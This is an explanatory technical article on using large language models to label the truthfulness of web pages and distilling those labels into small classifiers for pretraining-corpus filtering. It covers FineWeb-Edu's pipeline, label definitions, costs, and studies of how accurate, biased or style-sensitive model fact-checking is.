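# Distilling Language-Model Truthfulness Judgments into Small Classifiers for Web-Scale Text

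## How a large model's judgments become a filter for a whole corpus

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most of that learning happens in the first stage of training, called pretraining, on a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens, many of them from the public web. The web contains errors, hoaxes and outdated claims, so a developer might want to remove false pages before training begins. Another large language model could judge each page, but running it over the whole corpus would cost too much. For other qualities of text, the standard solution is to have the large model judge a sample, then train a much smaller model to imitate those judgments and grade the remaining pages. Developers have so far used this method mostly to grade educational value. Whether it also works for truth depends on what the small model learns.

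The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has been growing since 2007. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 of these snapshots into FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Raw crawls are full of menus, boilerplate, gibberish and duplicate pages, and training on such text can make a model worse. Filtering too hard also does damage, because it leaves too little text to train on. They first applied a blocklist of adult sites, a language detector and rules about repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens of English. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot cut that to 20 trillion. Further rules filtered pages by their layout, for example by dropping any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines ended in punctuation.

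Rules like these take little compute, but a count of punctuation marks can't separate a good explanation of photosynthesis from a fluent advertisement. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier trained to pick out pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Such a classifier measures resemblance to a reference collection, and the developer has little control over which kind of resemblance counts. A large language model can instead judge pages against a written definition. Meta used this approach for Llama 3 and Microsoft used a similar one for Phi-3, but neither company released its classifier. Penedo and colleagues released theirs, along with the prompt, the labels and the filtered corpus, which they named FineWeb-Edu.

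The *teacher* is the large model that supplies the labels, the *student* is the small model that learns to reproduce them, and *distillation* is training the student on the teacher's outputs.

### FineWeb-Edu, step by step

The first step is to give the teacher model an extract from a web page and a rubric for adding up points to a score from 0 to 5. A page earns one point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. It earns a second for addressing matters pertinent to education, even if superficially or in a disorganised way. The third point is for coherent text that introduces key concepts of a school curriculum, the fourth for something like a textbook chapter in a clear and consistent style, and the fifth for a page perfectly suited to teaching children. The teacher model writes a justification of up to 100 words, then gives the total.

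Hugging Face, the company where the researchers built the corpus, explains two of the choices in *FineWeb*, its web report on the same work. The additive scale worked better than asking the teacher to pick a single predefined category, because the teacher can reason about each point in turn. The rubric focuses on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because the teacher might otherwise favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

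None of the five points depends on the page being true, so a well-organised lesson with the wrong dates meets every criterion. The teacher model might still give such a page a lower score, but the prompt contains no instruction to do so.

In the second step, the teacher, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored a random sample of pages from one snapshot. The team also tried two Mixtral models and a jury that pooled the scores of all three, but found Llama alone the most reliable. Penedo and colleagues report 460,000 labelled pages, with 410,000 used for training and 50,000 for validation. The figure of 450,000 sometimes given for the sample comes from the web report, where it is the number of training pages out of roughly 500,000. The paper's figure of 460,000 is the better one because the released label file has 467,000 rows, according to the collection page for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu*.

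The third step is to train the student. It consists of an existing embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, with one new layer on top. An embedding model turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. If *e(x)* is the embedding of page *x*, the student's score is

*score(x) = w · e(x) + b*

where *w* holds one weight for each number in the list and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores come close to the teacher's. Penedo and colleagues kept the embedding model itself frozen, so distillation added nothing to what the embedding already captured. It only found the direction, among the distinctions already there, that best matches the teacher's scores. The embedding model has 110 million parameters, against the teacher's 70 billion, and takes in at most 512 tokens, which is a few hundred words.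 On a longer page the student's score rests on the opening.

The last step is to run the student over all 15 trillion tokens, round each score to a whole number and keep the pages that reach 3, so a raw score just above 2.5 is enough. This filter removed about 92% of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

Penedo and colleagues tested the effect of this filtering by training models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects where guessing gets 25%, the score rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu. On ARC, a test of grade-school science, it rose from 46% to 57%. A model needed only 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to reach the same MMLU score as with about 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test. Some of the ARC gain probably comes from the overlap between the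 test and the filter's rubric, which also describes grade-school material.

The filter favours pages on education, history and politics and reduces the share on business, entertainment and travel. The FineWeb-Edu model was better than the FineWeb model at predicting academic papers but much worse at predicting tweets. On tweets in African American English, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) was 575, compared with 247 for the FineWeb model.

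The work above dates from 2024. Later pipelines keep the same steps but attach several labels to each page and often use a larger student. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) trains a student with half a billion parameters on 14 dimensions, and *propella-1* (2026) covers 18 properties in 57 languages.

### How closely the student follows the teacher

The model card for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* compares the student's scores with the teacher's on 46,867 pages held out from training. They gave the same score to 71% of the pages. A filter, however, depends only on whether a page's score reaches the cut-off, which here is 3. The teacher scored 4,339 pages at 3 or higher and the student scored 3,513 that high, with 2,679 pages in both groups.

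*Precision* is the share of pages kept by the student that the teacher would also have kept, here 76% (2,679 of 3,513). *Recall* is the share of pages the teacher would have kept that the student also kept, here 62% (2,679 of 4,339). *F1* combines the two into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Here it is 68%.

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82% at the same cut-off, most likely because they averaged over both classes. The F1 is 68% for kept pages and 97% for discarded pages, which averages to 83%. The score for discarded pages is so high because more than nine pages in ten deserve discarding and the student gets nearly all of those right. Accuracy makes the student look even better. It matches the teacher's keep-or-discard decision on 95% of pages, but a filter that discarded everything would match it on 91%. When the class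 of interest is rare, the relevant score is the one for that class, and on a general web corpus false pages may well be rarer than pages with no educational value.

The *threshold*, the lowest score at which the filter keeps a page, trades precision against recall. The published counts show how steep this trade-off is. In this table, the target is always the 4,339 pages that the teacher scored 3 or higher, and only the student's threshold changes.

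| Student's cut-off | Pages kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,657 | 29% | 98% | 45% |
| 3 | 3,513 | 76% | 62% | 68% |
| 4 | 488 | 98% | 11% | 20% |

Most of the mistakes at a threshold of 3 are near misses. Of the 834 pages that the student wrongly kept, the teacher had given 764 a score of 2. The student is of little use for identifying the highest-scoring pages, since it gave only three fives while the teacher gave 125.

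The best threshold depends on what the corpus is for. Hugging Face chose 3 after training small models on the filtered text. Higher thresholds improved scores on knowledge tests but lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. The company also released a version with a threshold of 2, which has 5.4 trillion tokens.

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, by contrast, favored precision over recall. They wanted a corpus with nothing above the level of an American elementary school, so that they could study what a model can and cannot do when they know what it has never seen. Letting through one advanced page would harm that study more than losing many simple ones. On a test set of 460 passages of known grade level, their filter kept about 35% of the elementary passages and none of the harder ones, which is 100% precision and about 35% recall.

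All of the FineWeb-Edu percentages are calculated by treating the teacher's labels as correct, so they measure how closely the student imitates the teacher. If the teacher makes a systematic error, a student that copies it scores higher than one that avoids it. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had three people grade each of 100 pages by the FineWeb-Edu rubric, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a Llama teacher. The two researchers chose pages on which the student's score was easy to shift, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. Still, 0.77 points is a lot when the decision to keep a page depends on whether it scores a 2 or a 3.

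### What the student saves

Li and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu and also used a teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to sort text by grade level. They estimate that labelling all 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu this way would have cost about 46 million dollars, which works out to 35 dollars per million tokens. According to The Decoder's *Google makes Gemini 3 Flash the default for search*, the model launched at 0.50 dollars per million input tokens and 3 dollars per million output tokens. The estimate is therefore about seventy times the price of having the model read the text once, a difference that needs explaining.

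Li and colleagues count 6.95 billion samples in FineWeb-Edu, or about 190 tokens each. These must be snippets, since the collection page lists only 3.5 billion rows, but the paper doesn't describe how the text was split. Each snippet went through three setups, and the majority label was kept. The first setup used three hand-written prompts and cost 0.35 cents per snippet. The second used versions of the same prompts that an automatic search had improved, at 0.14 cents. The third used a single prompt with step-by-step reasoning, at 0.17 cents. Together, the setups cost 0.66 cents per snippet, or 45.9 million dollars for all 6.95 billion.

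That seems to mean seven calls for every snippet. Reading 190 tokens seven times costs less than 0.07 cents, about a tenth of the total. The rest goes to the instructions, which the model processes again in every call, and to its written answers, which could run to 1,024 tokens. A single call with 1,000 tokens of input and a 400-token answer would cost 0.17 cents, so the figures are ordinary for a teacher model that writes out explanations. Short snippets raise the overhead per token of text, because the instructions stay the same length.

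Using only the single reasoning prompt would lower the cost to about 12 million dollars, and Google charges half price for batch jobs that can wait. But FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that remained after filtering. Using the teacher to do that filtering would mean running it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb.

The student took 6,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, to process the whole of FineWeb. At an assumed 3 dollars an hour (rental prices vary), that comes to 18,000 dollars. The table shows the cost of each option scaled to both corpora.

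| Method | FineWeb-Edu (1.3 trillion tokens) | FineWeb (15 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, vote over three setups | $46 million | $530 million |
| Teacher, one reasoning prompt | $12 million | $136 million |
| Same, at batch prices | $6 million | $68 million |
| Teacher reads once, no instructions or answer | $0.65 million | $7.5 million |
| Student, at $3 per GPU hour | $1,600 | $18,000 |

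The comparison slightly favours the student, which processes only the first 512 tokens of a page, but that doesn't explain a gap of several thousand times. The 460,000 labels for the training sample cost only about 3,000 dollars, at 0.66 cents each. A developer can therefore afford to use long prompts and several votes from the teacher, as long as the teacher labels only the sample.

Li and colleagues eventually did the same, training two students on the teacher's labels. The first was very light and handled the bulk of the text. The second took fifty times as much compute to run and handled the 266 million snippets that the first had kept as candidates. A chain like this, in which lighter models discard most of the text and heavier ones judge the rest, is called a *cascade*.

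Using the teacher to judge truth would probably cost more than using it to judge educational value, because it would need to look up some claims. Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches on top of the tokens, so one search for each of the 6.95 billion snippets would add $97 million. The case for a student is therefore, if anything, stronger for truth than for educational value, provided that the student can learn to judge truth.

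### From educational value to truth

Educational value suits this method because most of the evidence for it is in the text. An embedding model can detect a school topic, an orderly explanation or a set of exercises from the wording, without checking whether the explanation is correct.

A page's style can raise its score from the student classifier even when its content stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a large model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu student rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 to 7% of the pages crossed the cut-off. The student kept only 7.5% of pages in Hugging Face's validation sample, so the change of style let in almost as large a share of pages as the filter normally admits.

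The student's higher score for a clearly rewritten page may be partly justified, because the rubric gives points for coherence and clear style. A truth classifier's higher score for a false page rewritten as an encyclopedia article would not be justified, because the page is still just as false.

A history lesson that dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1648 and a copy that says 1658 deserve the same, or nearly the same, educational score under the rubric. But that sentence needs opposite truth labels in the two copies. The rest of the page may not show which date is right, so the student would have to know it. Other falsehoods are easier to spot, such as when a page contradicts itself, gets a sum wrong, or sells a miracle cure in the usual language of such advertisements. A student trained on truth labels will surely learn some of these signs, but it is unclear whether it learns anything else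 about truth.

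## What a truthfulness label could mean

A page can be truthful in one sense and not in another. For example, the history lesson dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1658, and whether that error should count against the page depends on what the label records. The label could record at least six different things.

| Label | What it records | What the labeller must know |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the claims | Whether the things the page states are so | The facts, and the date to which they apply |
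| Technical correctness | Whether definitions, calculations and methods meet the standards of a field | The field, well enough to redo the working |
| Factual density | How many checkable claims the page contains, true or not | Only the text, and a definition of "checkable" |
| Reliability of the source | How often the author or publisher is right | Who published the page, and their record |
| Sincerity of the author | Whether the author believed the claims | What the author believed at the time |
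| Support by a given document | Whether a supplied source backs the claims | That source, and nothing else about the world |

The Westphalia sentence is false, so it counts against the page on truth. Technical correctness hardly applies to a single date, and a labeller would probably treat the error as minor. Factual density is unaffected, because the sentence makes one checkable claim with either date. If the lesson comes from a good university's website, the source is still reliable. The author was insincere only if they knew the right date, and mistyped digits are common. A labeller who checks the sentence against a textbook with the same wrong date has to label it supported.

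Sincerity is the hardest of these to label from text, since a liar and a mistaken author can write the same sentence. A lie can also be true if the liar has the facts wrong. The labelling prompt in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), a study of social media posts, leaves out intent and defines misinformation only by its conflict with evidence or consensus. A developer cleaning a corpus can ignore intent too, because a wrong date is an error whether or not the author knew it was wrong.

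Labeling pages by the reliability of their source takes little work, since one grade covers every page on a site. But the label is wrong when a good newspaper makes a mistake or an unreliable site publishes a correct recipe. The grade may also depend on information that isn't in the text, in which case a student model that reads only the text has to infer the source from how the page is written.

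A page full of factual claims is easy to mistake for a truthful one. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang et al., 2025) mentions an earlier set of quality criteria that included "facts and trivia", and a page of invented statistics could score well on such a criterion. Counting claims is still useful, because calculating the share that are false requires knowing the total. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi et al., 2024) labels whether a sentence makes a factual claim. It counts a claim as verifiable if it is specific enough for a fact-checker to know what to look up. "Birmingham is small in population compared to London" meets this standard, but "Birmingham is small" does not. An opinion can also contain a factual claim, so a false statement about a COVID cure still counts if it begins with "I believe". By this definition, 521 of the 816 sentences in the paper's test set of American governors' speeches make a factual claim.

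A *grounded judgment* is a verdict on whether a supplied source supports a claim. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy in language models, three annotators checked each reference answer using a supporting web page. Most pages in a crawl come without such a source, so judging their claims this way would require finding one first.

### Cases that are neither plainly true nor plainly false

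A novelist who sets a murder in an invented house is neither lying nor mistaken, because she isn't claiming that it happened. But the same novel may also contain facts, such as which river London stands on, and a truth score for the whole book would mix these with the invented statements. A developer could avoid this by labeling the type of text first and setting fiction aside before judging truth. *propella-1*, for example, has a "creative" content type that includes stories, poems and other fiction.

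Satire is harder because the author imitates a factual report and some readers believe it. The prompt in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* counts satire as misleading if readers might take it for fact. The label then depends on the readers as well as the text. An article that fools nobody on a well-known satirical site may fool many people once somebody copies it elsewhere. Extracting the text for a corpus can have the same effect if it drops the site's name.

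Common Crawl goes back to 2007, so a truth label needs a rule about which date to judge a page by. "In 2009 the town had 50,000 inhabitants" stays true, but "The town has 50,000 inhabitants" becomes false as the town grows. A page containing the second sentence may be true as of the day it was crawled but false as of today, even though the 2009 census still supports it. *propella-1* grades pages for time-sensitivity, meaning how fast they lose their value. The grade doesn't record whether a page is already out of date, but it could help a developer pick out the pages whose dates need checking.

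On a disputed question, a labeller may know all the evidence and still be unable to choose between "true" and "false". Historians disagree about why several Bronze Age states collapsed around 1200 BC, so a page shouldn't be labelled "false" for blaming either drought or invaders. A labeller who relies on expert consensus needs a third option for such cases, such as "unresolved". The label also depends on how the page words its claim. "Historians have proved that drought was the cause" is false even if drought was the cause, because historians still disagree.

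### Asserting a claim and mentioning it

A page that debunks a myth usually has to repeat it. A writer who states "The claim that the vaccine alters DNA is wrong" asserts that the claim is wrong and only mentions the claim, a difference philosophers call the use-mention distinction. A truth label should depend on the assertion, which is true here. A classifier that reacts to "vaccine" near "alters DNA" will wrongly label it false.

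*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on false social media posts and on replies that corrected them. One was a fake-news classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model small enough to serve as a student. It flagged 97.9% of the corrections and 94.9% of the false posts as misinformation, so it wasn't telling the two apart. GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, flagged 10.2% of the corrections and 92.0% of the false posts.

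GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the corrections that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of the rest, even though quotation marks should make a mention easier to recognise. The group with quotation marks was probably small. Gligorić and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to quote word for word when the language is more extreme. They then gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, some worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. That cut the false alarms on corrections from 10.2% to 4.2%, while the share of false posts it caught fell only from 92.0% to 89.6%. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but these additions lengthen a teacher's prompt so little that there is no good reason to leave them out.

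Some prompts leave out the author's stance. In *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026), the model labels whether a post contains statements "related to" a COVID-19 conspiracy theory, and a post debunking such a theory is surely related to it. The scheme in *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale* (2024) does account for whether the author promotes or debunks the theory.

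Labelling the author's position is difficult even as a standalone task. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 900 Reddit comments about three false claims to compare how well models could separate comments that spread the claim, comments that corrected it and everything else. The best prompted general-purpose model reached an average F1 of 50% over the three classes, while a RoBERTa model trained on the task reached 62%. Corrections often contain explicit signs such as cited evidence, whereas people who believe a claim may only imply it. The RoBERTa model was trained and tested on comments about the same three claims, so it might do worse on new ones. Still, a small model trained on human labels beat much larger prompted models, which suggests that the teacher's labels could limit a student here more than the student's size does.

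Tone is a poor guide to whether a post supports or opposes a claim. *Angry but Accurate* (Choi, 2026) compared 264,737 posts about COVID-19 and found somewhat more anger, disgust and sadness in posts opposing false claims than in posts supporting them.

A page that reports a false claim without correcting it is harder to label than one that debunks it. Ni and colleagues treat citing another person's words as a factual claim, because a fact-checker can find out whether the person said them. By that standard, "The minister said that the well water cures arthritis" is true if the minister said it, even if the water doesn't cure arthritis. But a reader may come away believing that it does. The labelling instructions need to specify whether the minister's claim counts against the page, or labellers will treat such cases inconsistently.

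### Claim, passage or page

Suppose a sound article makes 40 claims and gets one date wrong. A labeller who grades single claims marks 39 as true and one as false. A labeller who grades passages marks down the paragraph with the wrong date. If the label is "contains a falsehood" and covers the whole page, it applies to the entire article.

Many decent pages would fail this way. If each of *n* claims is true with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

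*P(no error on the page) = pⁿ*

Forty claims is a realistic number for a factual page. The 23.6 billion pages in the *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) corpus average about 1,000 tokens, or very roughly 40 sentences.

| Claims on the page | Chance of no error if 95% of claims are true | Chance of no error if 99% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

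A filter that removes every page with a falsehood would discard 87% of 40-claim pages if each claim had a 95% chance of being true. It would also favour short pages over long ones that are just as accurate.

In reality, errors cluster on bad pages, which makes the result less extreme. Suppose nine pages in ten are 99% accurate and the tenth is only 59% accurate. The average is still 95%, but about 60% of pages now contain no errors. The filter would still discard a third of the 99%-accurate pages.

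Labelling mistakes also accumulate over a page. A teacher that wrongly rejects 2% of true claims would flag at least one claim as false on 55% of 40-claim pages that are entirely true. Truncation adds another source of error if the student, like the FineWeb-Edu student, processes only the first 512 tokens. If a 1,000-token page contains a single false claim, that claim has about an even chance of falling in the part that is cut off. When it does, training teaches the student to associate an accurate opening with falsity.

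Labeling smaller units of text means discarding fewer true claims along with the false ones. At 95% accuracy, a 40-claim page has on average 38 true claims and 2 false ones. If errors are independent, discarding every page with an error loses about 16 true claims for each false one. Splitting the page into ten passages of four claims and discarding only the faulty passages reduces that to about 3. Deleting single claims loses no true ones if the labels are right, though the remaining text may no longer be coherent. The pipeline in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) deletes incorrect claims from documents and merges the rest into a training set.

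Labelling claims takes many more verdicts than labelling pages, and a sentence may be impossible to check on its own. Ni and colleagues show annotators the sentences before and after each statement, because one like "we got it done" can't be understood without them.

A developer who wants to keep or discard whole pages can instead use the *share* of false claims. In the example with nine good pages and one bad one, a limit of one false claim in five would keep nearly all the good pages and remove more than 99% of the bad ones. The article with one wrong date has a share of 2.5% and would pass easily, but so would a medical page with 39 correct statements about a drug and a tenfold error in the dose.

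*Severity grades* can separate those two pages, because the labeller judges how much damage the errors do. The wrong date is a minor flaw, while the wrong dose makes the page dangerous. PolitiFact, the fact-checking organisation whose verdicts Lee and colleagues used, grades single claims in a similar way, on a six-level scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The disadvantage is that the labeller must also decide which claims matter, so two people who agree on every fact can still choose different grades.

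Of these options, a severity grade that covers only what the page asserts seems the most useful for filtering whole pages. It would have separate values for fiction and unresolved questions. The label could also include the share of the page's claims that are false, which is easier to define than severity.

### What published rubrics measure

Developers who label web pages for training have mostly measured properties other than truth. None of *propella-1*'s 18 properties is truth. The closest is "content quality", which covers writing, substance and presentation. Its rubric lists "questionable information" as a sign of poor quality, alongside awkward phrasing and confusing organisation, but a well-written false page may show none of the other signs. Another property, "information density", is the ratio of valuable information to repetition and padding. It is similar to factual density but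 doesn't require judging whether the information is checkable.

*Essential-Web v1.0* has a category called "technical correctness". The labeller chooses one of five grades, or "indeterminate" if the page gives too little context to judge.

| Grade | Main wording of the definition |
|---|---|
| Technically flawed | "significant errors, inaccuracies, undermining validity of contents" |
| Partially correct | "some technical correctness, but contains flaws, omissions, errors in calculation or terminology" |
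| Mostly correct | Correct apart from small problems, such as minor flaws, gaps or explanations that stop short |
| Highly correct | "precise definitions, accurate and clear explanations", with "at most minimal errors" |
| Exceptionally correct | "formal proofs, flawless technical content, precise calculations, and mastery of material" |

These are severity grades for a whole page, so one wrong date wouldn't give a good article a low grade. They also mix correctness with sophistication. A simple, error-free page may miss the top grade because it has no formal proofs, and omissions can lower the grade even though they aren't false statements. The scale suits a page on algebra much better than a report on an election. Essential AI, the company that built the corpus, used the scale in its filters for mathematics and medicine, which keep only pages that have one of the top two grades and meet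 conditions on topic and page type.

The prompt in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* comes closer to measuring truth in general. Its signs of misinformation include factual errors, altered images, outdated information, missing context, satire and unverified claims presented as fact. But the model returns only a number from 0 to 1. A score of 0.6 could come from an old population figure, a joke or a plain falsehood, and a student model trained on such scores would have no way to learn which of these produced a given score.

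Two other projects have a score with "accuracy" or "precision" in its name. Peng and colleagues rate documents from 1 to 5 on 14 criteria, including "accuracy". They checked their prompt against human ratings on 20 documents, half chosen as clearly good and half as clearly bad. This test can't show whether the teacher model notices a false claim in a well-written document.

Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, had a Llama model score 11.5 million medical texts from 1 to 5 on "precision and factual detail" without reference material. About 68% received a 5. Three clinicians reviewed the model's scores for medical relevance and safety on a sample of 60 texts, but not its scores for precision and factual detail, because those were too difficult to judge consistently without reference material.

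## How far the large model's own verdicts can be trusted

The Llama model that scored those medical texts used only the text and what it had learned in training. Such a verdict is a *closed-book judgment*, and it takes less compute than any other truth label a teacher can produce. Its accuracy matters because the student learns about truth only from the teacher's labels. With enough labels, the teacher's random mistakes can average out, but the student will reproduce any consistent ones.

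### Judging from memory and judging after a search

In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with and without web search. They used GPT-5.5 to turn misleading X posts from 2025, and the Community Notes that users wrote to correct them, into standalone claims about politics and finance. The models judged 3,578 of these claims, in five languages, as true or false. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

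| Model | Memory only | Memory, with reasoning | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38% | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 67% | 78% |
| Grok 4.3 | 54% | 72% | 84% |

GPT-5-nano without reasoning did no better than answering "true" every time, which would score 39%. Grok's 84% is better than it looks, because some of the reference labels are wrong. When the researchers independently checked a sample of claims, they agreed with only 90% of the labels. But these claims are unusually easy to search for, because somebody had already researched each disputed post and linked to the evidence. Nobody has done that for most claims in a web crawl.

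Poor search results can make a model's verdicts less accurate than no search at all. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence and conflicting evidence. The model got 81% right from memory and 87% with evidence picked by human annotators, a difference of only four claims. With passages from a simple keyword search, it got 38% right. Letting it ask for a second search raised that to 48%.

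The 38% score probably understates the model's ability. The keyword search rarely found the relevant documents, and a model that answers "not enough evidence" about irrelevant passages is following its instructions, even though the scoring counts that answer as wrong. The 81% score may overstate its ability, because AVeriTeC dates from 2023 and the model's training data may have included published fact-checks of these claims. Still, a teacher's prompt should clearly allow it to answer from memory when a search finds nothing useful.

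Older models did much worse from memory. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, could reproduce PolitiFact's six-level verdicts on about 6,000 claims. Without search or reasoning, the models had a macro-F1 of roughly 10 to 30%. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 50 points, and 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. When given summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o reached 90%. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mostly had to find the right summary and copy the answer.

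*SciTrue (2026)* is a better test of whether models can use evidence. In this system, several models check scientific claims against supplied evidence, and it reached a pair-accuracy of 96.2% on the development set once GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had joined. The system took advantage of the claims coming in pairs, which a web page wouldn't offer. Even so, current models seem to make few mistakes when they have the right document, and finding that document is harder than checking a claim against it.

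All of these tests use claims that somebody thought worth checking. Most statements on an ordinary page, such as that London stands on the Thames, are much easier to judge, so a teacher's error rate per claim should be lower on a web crawl than on these tests, though it is unclear by how much. Even with a low error rate, a teacher can misjudge several claims on a long page.

### Medical texts and political news

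A teacher for a web corpus has to judge whole passages, in which most statements may be correct. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, built from 27,116 Chinese medical texts, most of them from a company's unpublished encyclopedia. Seven language models voted to remove texts that were too simple, too specialised or malformed. Three licensed medical professionals then labelled each remaining text correct or incorrect and marked the exact words that were wrong. The researchers also dropped every text that all seven models had classified correctly. The final set has 2,116 texts, half of them correct and half containing a single error.

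Medical professionals reached an F1 of 75% at spotting the incorrect texts. The best of the 20 models, Doubao-Seed-1.6 in its thinking mode, reached 71%, as did XiaoYi, a medical model from the researchers' own company. These scores are only modestly better than the 67% that calling every text incorrect would give, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not exceed.

The main problem was false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 caught 91% of the incorrect texts, but its precision was only 55%, which means it also flagged about 75% of the correct ones. He and colleagues call this "over-criticism". The false-alarm rate would be much lower on ordinary medical pages, because the researchers had removed the easy texts. Newer models would probably do better as well. But a teacher that behaved even partly like this would label many sound medical pages false.

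The models also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. When the task also required pointing to the error, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 fell from 69% to 55%, while the professionals' fell only from 75% to 70%. A developer can guard against this by making the teacher quote the false words and correct them, which gives a human reviewer something specific to check.

DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged 75% of correct texts on its own, but only 49% when it was given related texts from the same source. These related texts also raised its F1 at locating errors from 61% to 68%. Passages retrieved from medical journals and guidelines raised that F1 only to 62%, apparently because they were often irrelevant.

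Models scored much higher in an earlier study of political news. *Fact or Fiction?* (Chatrath, Lotif and Raza, 2024) collected 6,100 articles on North American politics from May 2023 to May 2024. Five small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, labelled the articles as factually correct or incorrect. Their accuracy was 75 to 81% with no examples in the prompt and 82 to 89% with five.

These figures are hard to trust because of how the reference labels were made. Language models chose each label by majority vote and human reviewers then checked it, but a reviewer who sees a plausible label may simply accept it. On a sample of 500 articles, the reference labels agreed with the best annotator, Llama-3-8B, 87% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used as a separate judge, agreed with Llama-3-8B only 76% of the time.

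Llama-3-8B's training data also end in March 2023, before the first of these articles appeared. The model couldn't have learned of the events they reported during training, so it must have relied on background knowledge, plausibility or the way the articles were written. Today's models have far more knowledge, but a teacher model must still rely on the same clues to judge an unfamiliar claim.

### Whether the teacher judges by style

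A *style proxy* is a feature of wording, tone, topic or source that is correlated with falsehood in the training data but doesn't make a text false. If the teacher relies on such proxies, the student will learn them from the labels. In a study by He and colleagues, models were better at spotting errors in fabricated medical misinformation than in encyclopedia entries. This could be because the models judged by style, but it could also be because the fabricated claims contained cruder errors.

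Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, measured how often four models called genuine articles fake. The models judged 1,421 genuine pieces of celebrity gossip and 379 genuine pieces of hard news from GossipCop, a collection of news labelled real or fake, using only each article's text. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the gossip fake but only 7.4% of the hard news. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the gossip and 12.1% of the hard news fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely called genuine articles fake and showed no clear gap between gossip and hard news.

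To test whether the writing style caused the gap, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the genuine gossip articles as hard news. If style were the cause, the rewritten articles should have set off fewer false alarms. DeepSeek called five of the 50 fake before the rewrite and five after, with three verdicts changing from fake to real and three from real to fake. GPT-5.2's false alarms rose from 11 to 16.

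This suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation, but the experiment was small and changed more than the style. The rewritten articles were 40% shorter on average and lost about half of their named people, places and organisations. Such details help a model recognise a true story, so losing them may have cancelled out any benefit from the more sober tone.

The topic may matter more than the tone. Lai read the models' explanations for 85 false alarms and found that 35 described claims about private life as impossible to verify and 27 described entertainment journalism as untrustworthy (six did both). A model's explanation doesn't always give the real cause of its verdict, but it makes little difference to a developer whether the teacher is reacting to the tone of gossip or to its subject, since neither makes an article false.

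The name of the source can also influence a verdict. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable and compared the results with ratings by journalists at the company NewsGuard. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached an F1 of 86% when given the home page and 78% when given only the web address. For GPT-4o mini, including the page raised F1 by only two points, from 77% to 79%.

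Reputation is a sensible basis for rating a news site, but a weak one for deciding whether a particular article is true. Among the sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, all six models also mistakenly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate right-leaning language with misinformation because the two often appear together in training data.

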